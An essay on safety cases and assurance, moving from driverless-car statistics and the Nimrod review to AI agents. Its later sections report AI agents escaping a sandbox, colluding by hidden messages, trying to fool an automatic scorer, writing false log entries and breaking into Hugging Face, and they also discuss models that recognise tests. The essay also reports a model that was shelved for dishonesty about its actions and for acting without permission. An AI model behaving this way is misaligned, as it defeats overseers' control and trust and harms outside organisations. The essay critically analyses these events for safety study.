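*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

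That is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

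Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has since driven most of that distance with the public on board. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo drove 50 million of those miles after the end of March. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

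This does not establish that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The 275 million miles must be free of deaths, and Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths, saying it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its figures imply about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. If one person died in those crashes, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach in spring 2027 if nobody else died. The American average is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its figures. Waymo advises against using the average because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

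The evidence on injuries is much better. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance. These are the company's own calculations, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also studied 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Clubic, it found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

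Critics object to such comparisons. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, so there is often nobody in the car to be hurt. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, inside its car or not, and that crashes in which an airbag goes off have fallen by about as much. This seems a good answer. *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026) reports the complaint that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show that automatic braking works. This objection matters more to someone choosing between a Waymo ride and a new car with automatic braking than to a city deciding whether to allow Waymo on its streets.

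Phil Koopman, an expert on driverless safety, argued in the email discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that a good average can hide concentrations of risk. For example, a fleet could protect its passengers at the expense of pedestrians and still have fewer crashes overall. Waymo's figures show no sign of that problem, since its injury crashes with pedestrians are down 93 percent, but there may be other problems that nobody has thought to check for.

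Waymo says it decides before each release whether its cars are safe enough, using a safety case, and treats these crash statistics as a check afterwards.

### What breaks the formula

The formula works only if every trial is a fair sample of what comes later, which stops being true if conditions change. Waymo's five cities have hardly any snow, so its record there is weak evidence about how its cars would perform in a Toronto winter. If the valve supplier starts selling in boxes of 100, the 2,995 earlier clean orders show very little about the next one. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) states more generally that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and that engineers cannot produce it once and for all.

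Updates cause a similar problem, because a new version of the software is strictly a new system. Dstl advises testing again after every change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that dividing them would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions. If the count started again with every release, Waymo would have to drive for about 16 months without an update to reach 275 million miles. Pooling is reasonable as long as most updates are improvements. But a bad update would barely change an average over 271 million miles, so the pooled figure is a poor way to detect one.

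Trials may also not be independent. If all 2,995 orders are for the same valve from the same supplier, the manufacturer has come close to running one test 2,995 times. Similarly, if a fleet of cars runs identical software that misjudges flooded roads, it could drive safely through years of dry weather and then have a dozen crashes in one afternoon.

### Confirming what one already believes

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod, having flown for more than thirty years, was "safe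 anyway". In preparing the safety case, they missed the best chance to notice that fuel could reach a very hot pipe.

Nancy Leveson thinks safety cases encourage this kind of failure. In a 2011 paper on their use in regulation, she argued that confirmation bias leads people who have to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and stop once they find some. She wants engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave similarly suggested calling the documents "risk cases".

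Bloomfield and Rushby want to keep the method but say that a strong assurance case should also go through "dialectical examination", in which people argue against it. The case should end up "indefeasible", meaning that nobody can think of any credible new information that would overturn the decision. A defeater is a reason why some step in the argument could be wrong. The people who write the case should record each defeater they or their critics can think of, and either answer it with evidence or change the system.

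The repeated valve order is a defeater for the small case above. The manufacturer could answer it by making the program check for outstanding orders before it places a new one, and by adding tests of that check to the evidence. A change in packaging is another defeater, which the manufacturer might answer by requiring suppliers to give a month's notice.

This is an improvement because readers can see which objections the authors considered and how they responded. It does less to address motive, since people who are already sure that a plane is safe can list a few easy objections and refute them. The people in charge of the Nimrod accepted its safety case even though many of the hazards on its long list were unresolved. So it also matters whether somebody independent looks for defeaters and has the power to refuse approval. Dstl's rule of thumb is that a team that has found no evidence against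 its own system probably hasn't looked hard enough.

### Why learned components are difficult

Programmers can explain why a conventional program does what it does. If it orders 100 valves, they can point to the line of code responsible and say why it is there. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers then hope the network will work on all similar cases. Engineers usually cannot explain why it should.

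There may also be no specification to verify it against. Dstl points out that training data partly defines the requirements. A developer who cannot define a pedestrian in code provides thousands of pictures of pedestrians instead. Nobody can check that the network fully meets a requirement to recognise "things like these". The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)*, a list of unsolved problems from the University of York, includes how to show that training and test sets cover enough of the world, and how to be sure that a machine that goes on learning in use is still safe.

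Small changes to an image can have large effects on a network's output. Researchers have made stickers that cause image-recognition software to misread a traffic sign, and have changed the software's answer completely by altering pictures in ways no human would notice. Networks therefore lack the margin of safety that makes a boiler test informative.

This affects the calculation, because the step from *n* failure-free hours to 10*n* depended on the engineers' prior confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with learned components may not qualify for that multiplier. Without it, developers must again rely on counting hours and miles.

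### Guarding the component or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two strategies for learned components, which can be mixed to varying degrees. One is to assume as little as possible about the component and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can assure in the ordinary way. The other is to gain confidence in the component itself.

Guarding works best in cases like a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can track its position, and an ordinary guidance system can take over if it is about to leave. Neither uses AI, so the safety argument hardly depends on what the learned component does. Designers can sometimes change the task to make this possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track so that it doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

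The purchasing program could have a guard too, but its designer would have to choose carefully what the guard checks. A limit of 200 valves per order would fail if the program counted boxes as single valves, because the program would report an order for 100 and a guard that relied on this figure would let it through. The price is a better signal. The storeroom's usual 100 valves cost $40, so a few lines of code could hold any order that costs more than five times the usual amount for that part. The guard would stop the $4,000 order, which costs 100 times the usual amount, and would not need any information about boxes to do so.

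The first guard's problem is much worse in a driverless car. A guard can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anyone, but it needs everyone's position, which normally comes from a learned component. If that component misses a pedestrian, so does the guard. In the 2018 Uber crash, the software kept changing its classification of the victim, which prevented it from predicting her path. A guard that relied on the same software could not have predicted her path either.

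A separate emergency brake with simple sensors and no AI can help, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that it mainly prevents forward collisions, while one study sorted crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. Tests of the automatic brakes in ordinary cars found that they did not prevent sideways collisions at intersections. Such a brake may also stop the car abruptly for no reason, which is why Uber had switched its own off.

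Engineers might instead add a second learned system, built separately from the first. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this reasoning naive. Some situations are hard for any system, so both may fail at once. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged her along the road. The training data for two separately built systems might easily include no example of that.

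They prefer an arrangement like the one in nuclear power stations. A control system runs the plant, a second system steps in if the plant drifts towards danger, and a simple, thoroughly assured shutdown system is the last resort. The safety argument relies on the shutdown system, while the second system makes sure that shutdown is rarely needed. In a car, a second learned system could fill the middle role, with the crude emergency brake as the last resort.

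To gain confidence in the learned component, developers adapt the ordinary method as far as they can. They list the hazards, assemble training data that covers them, and test the result. Smith's *How to achieve safe, trusted, and resilient autonomous systems* describes templates from York that set out how a given kind of test result should lead to a given level of confidence. Researchers have also tried to prove that small changes to an image cannot change a network's answer, and to identify which groups of artificial neurons represent which concepts. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby judged that the proofs worked only for fairly simple systems and that the work on concepts was still some way from what assurance needs. They welcome all these methods as good practice but think they are not yet an adequate basis for assuring what a car perceives.

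Waymo's crash record is a different kind of reason for confidence in learned components, and a strong one with respect to injuries. But it became available only after the cars had driven many millions of miles on public roads, so it could not have justified putting them there in the first place.

A guard is the better choice where a simple device can detect the harm, as with the drone. It helps less where detecting the harm takes the same abilities as doing the job. The price check would stop the $4,000 order, but it would not stop the program from buying 150 valves every month for a machine that the factory had scrapped. To catch that, the guard would have to work out what the factory needs, which is the job the manufacturer bought the program to do.

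## Assurance for today's AI agents

An AI agent is harder to assure than a component that only recognises pedestrians, because it may take many steps between one human check and the next. Suppose a newer purchasing program runs on a language model and restocks the whole storeroom in 100 steps, such as reading a stock count, looking up a part or filling in an order. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of a run without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require about 99.9 percent accuracy at each step.

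An agent with more autonomy takes more steps between reviews. If a manager checked and corrected the work after every ten steps, each set of ten would be free of mistakes about 90 percent of the time. Without those checks, a mistake at step 3 could affect the next 97 steps.

Real mistakes are rarely independent, so 37 percent is not a forecast. A coding agent that runs its program and sees it crash can fix the fault, which improves its chances. Where nothing reveals the mistake, later steps build on it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, give long-range planning as an example, because nobody can check whether a plan was the best one and early errors compound over later steps.

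Mistakes can also share a cause. Suppose each run deals with one supplier, and the program misreads the units of one supplier in 100. It still gets 99 percent of steps right on average, but 99 runs in 100 have no mistakes and the other is wrong at every step. If the manufacturer watched 50 runs, each with a supplier picked at random, it would have a 60 percent chance of seeing no mistakes.

Longer runs also give an agent more chances to take actions nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

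### Systems that can recognise a test

Agency causes a different problem because an agent, in Kenton and colleagues' sense, adapts its policy to the effects of its actions. Those actions often have different effects in a test, where a grader scores them, so a system that can tell it is being tested may follow a different policy there. A thermostat works the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it, but until 2015 the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars cut emissions when it detected an official test. Engineers designed the software to do this, whereas an AI agent could learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it.

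Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. In measurements published since 2025, leading models could tell transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use much better than chance, though not perfectly. Some models have also written in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, and whether it does is harder to measure.

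The effect on testing could be large. Suppose the program recognises nine in ten of the manufacturer's 2,995 test orders, perhaps because they all go to a made-up supplier, and handles those more carefully. Then only about 300 orders are evidence about ordinary use, and 300 clean orders support a limit of one bad order in 100, not one in 1,000. If the program recognises every test order, the manufacturer has learned nothing about how it handles real ones.

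According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds for blocking those that do. One way to track this is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI also proposed hiding this reasoning from the automated graders used in training, because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning might learn to leave it out and otherwise behave as before.

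### Three arguments for safety

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. These explanations mostly rest on one of three claims: the system cannot cause a given harm, safeguards would prevent that harm, or the system's dispositions are good enough that it would not try to cause it.

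To show that a model cannot break into a defended network, for example, testers have to try hard to make it succeed. They give it good tools and plenty of time, and switch off the filters that would normally block such work. If it still fails, it will probably fail in ordinary use too, unless the testers missed a better method or the model held back. This argument is the easiest to follow, but it stops working once the model succeeds, and the developer then needs another. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

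In the argument from safeguards, developers accept that the model may be able to do harm and may try. They rely on barriers, such as a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and monitors that watch what the model does. The evidence comes from attempts to get past these barriers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes. This is sensible, but a boiler inspector could test well above the boiler's working pressure, whereas no developer has an attacker much stronger than its newest model. The argument therefore weakens as models improve, and developers have to retest a sandbox that held last year's model.

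If a model could do the harm and might get past the safeguards, the developer has to rely on its dispositions. Evidence about those dispositions includes how the model behaves in many settings, what training rewarded, and what researchers can learn from its internal workings. This evidence gets harder to collect as models become more capable, because a more capable model is likely to be better at recognising tests and may produce work that people cannot check. Greater capability does not automatically make dispositions worse, though, and a better model may understand more accurately what its users want.

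Bad results on these tests are more informative than good ones, since a model that behaved well only when tested would get good results too. OpenAI acted on bad results in September, when it shelved its planned GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

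*Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company relies on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's dispositions, and relies more on those dispositions as the model gains wider access. So once the public is using the model, assurance depends more on the claim about its dispositions, which is the hardest to support.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure its models' full capabilities, so the test was safe only if the sandbox contained them. Safely gathering evidence for an argument about the models' capabilities therefore depended on a second safety argument, about containment.

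The claim that failed was that agents in the test could not reach the outside world. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it had already been false for weeks:

- By 26 May, agents in training runs had found a way onto the internet, and an internal team noticed some disallowed access.
- On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing a shared internal service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
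- On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator control of that service. They took it offline and closed the gaps they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.
- Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July.

Each of the early events was a defeater for the claim of isolation. Staff fixed the particular fault in July, but the tests continued as though the claim still held. The people responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that agents had been leaving messages for one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

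Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

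Broken test questions contributed to the cheating. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed with each other. Agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI also reviewed the research model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing of the surrounding systems, and that such behaviour had increased as training went on. So there was already evidence against relying on the model's dispositions, but nobody had put it together before the test.

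The two reports disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes agents trying to find the solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that many already had a way to produce the correct answer. METR's account is more troubling, because stopping agents from finding answers online would not stop them from trying to fool the scorer.

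The reports also differ about the records. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained false entries produced by agents, all in small experiments. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be right if the logs were intact but the output they recorded was false. OpenAI has since recommended storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which would not help with an entry that was false when it was made.

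OpenAI then replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the engineers already knew what had happened when they built the system. A separate escape in September was a better test. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In June, however, staff had seen an alert and decided not to stop the run, so faster alerts alone would not have been enough.

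### Safety cases before training

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write a safety case before a frontier model goes through reinforcement learning. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the main terms. Several senior people, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

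The automatic pause is an improvement because stopping a run no longer depends on a decision by tired staff. It would not have worked in June, however, because staff acknowledged the alert. The vetoes are useful if the reviewers look for defeaters, but the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model. The Nimrod's safety case also had reviewers, and it was still seriously flawed.

The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie safety cases to deployment in a given context, which adds a further difficulty because a model in training has no settled context yet. Its developer may not know what the model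 will be able to do by the end of the run, so a case written at the start would need rechecking during training.

By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It had resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, after a pause following the September escape, and now trains them without live internet access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They argued that even a system with entirely good dispositions could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond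 what people can understand.

OpenAI suggested basing the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores would be hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

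### Who gives the assurance

A buyer or regulator who reads that a model is safe can ask who chose the claim, who saw the evidence, and who could have stopped the model if the evidence had been bad. The table applies these questions to four sources of assurance.

| Source | Who chooses the claim | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | The developer | The developer, and others as far as it publishes | The developer |
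| Outside evaluators working inside the company, such as METR at OpenAI | Both, by agreement | The evaluators see what the developer provides | The developer |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer, by writing its own safety framework | An outside auditor, every year | The developer, though the state can seek fines |
| White House accord | Mostly the company | The company and its external auditor | The company |

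Developers' own reports can be frank, and much of what is publicly known about the warnings before the July break-in comes from OpenAI. But the company decided what to examine and when to publish, and readers have little way to check what it left out.

METR's investigation was more independent, within limits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and the company provided more data when they pointed out gaps. However, OpenAI set the period to be examined, and the agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned fixes would succeed, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report discloses any removal that mattered to its conclusions.

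METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that it had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in that analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to trace bad behaviour back to training and to judge whether the developer's remedies would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as American transport accident investigators. The comparison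 is good because those investigators don't need an airline's permission to begin.

Outside evaluators can still find weaknesses that a company has missed. In October, METR and Redwood reported several new ones in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says OpenAI told the two evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified this.

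Illinois Senate Bill 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2028, will require the largest developers to undergo outside audits and publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million for a first breach and $3 million for later ones. WTOP reports that it is the first American state law to require an outside audit every year. New York's law had required only one, when a developer became large enough to be covered.

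The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a developer could do everything it had promised and still release something risky. The purchasing program would pass such an audit every year because it never broke its $5,000 limit. The industry group TechNet complained that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Both criticisms are fair, and the second applied equally to the steamboat inspections of 1838.

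A framework can also leave out important systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models it has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that they get around oversight. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal prototype being tested, and it is unclear whether a compliance audit would have examined it.

The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor may still find problems, and a company that had signed in public would be embarrassed to ignore them. But a company could withdraw just when acting on the auditor's findings became expensive.

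According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. A common standard would be more useful than three separate frameworks because it would at least stop each developer from choosing its own claim, but the companies would be writing the standards that apply to them. None of these arrangements lets anyone outside the company keep a machine out of service until the evidence is good enough, as an aviation regulator can.

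### Agents of several organisations

All of this assumes that one organisation controls the agents. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In each successive situation, more failures arise from interactions that no single organisation can control.

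Suppose the supplier's program cuts its price whenever sales slow down, and the manufacturer's program buys extra when prices fall. Each program might pass all its owner's tests, yet together they could leave the manufacturer with too many valves through a series of small orders. The manufacturer could include an assumption about the supplier's program in its safety case, but it could not test that program and might not hear when the supplier updated it. A marketplace could require notice of updates, record both sides' messages and suspend either program. On the open internet, the manufacturer could only limit what its own program did.

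Evidence also gets divided between organisations. Hugging Face knew somebody had broken in, and OpenAI knew its agents had misbehaved, but they linked the two only after comparing findings on 20 July. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These outside organisations have to rely on a safety claim that they didn't choose and usually can't check. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems on 13 July, but only OpenAI could stop the runs.
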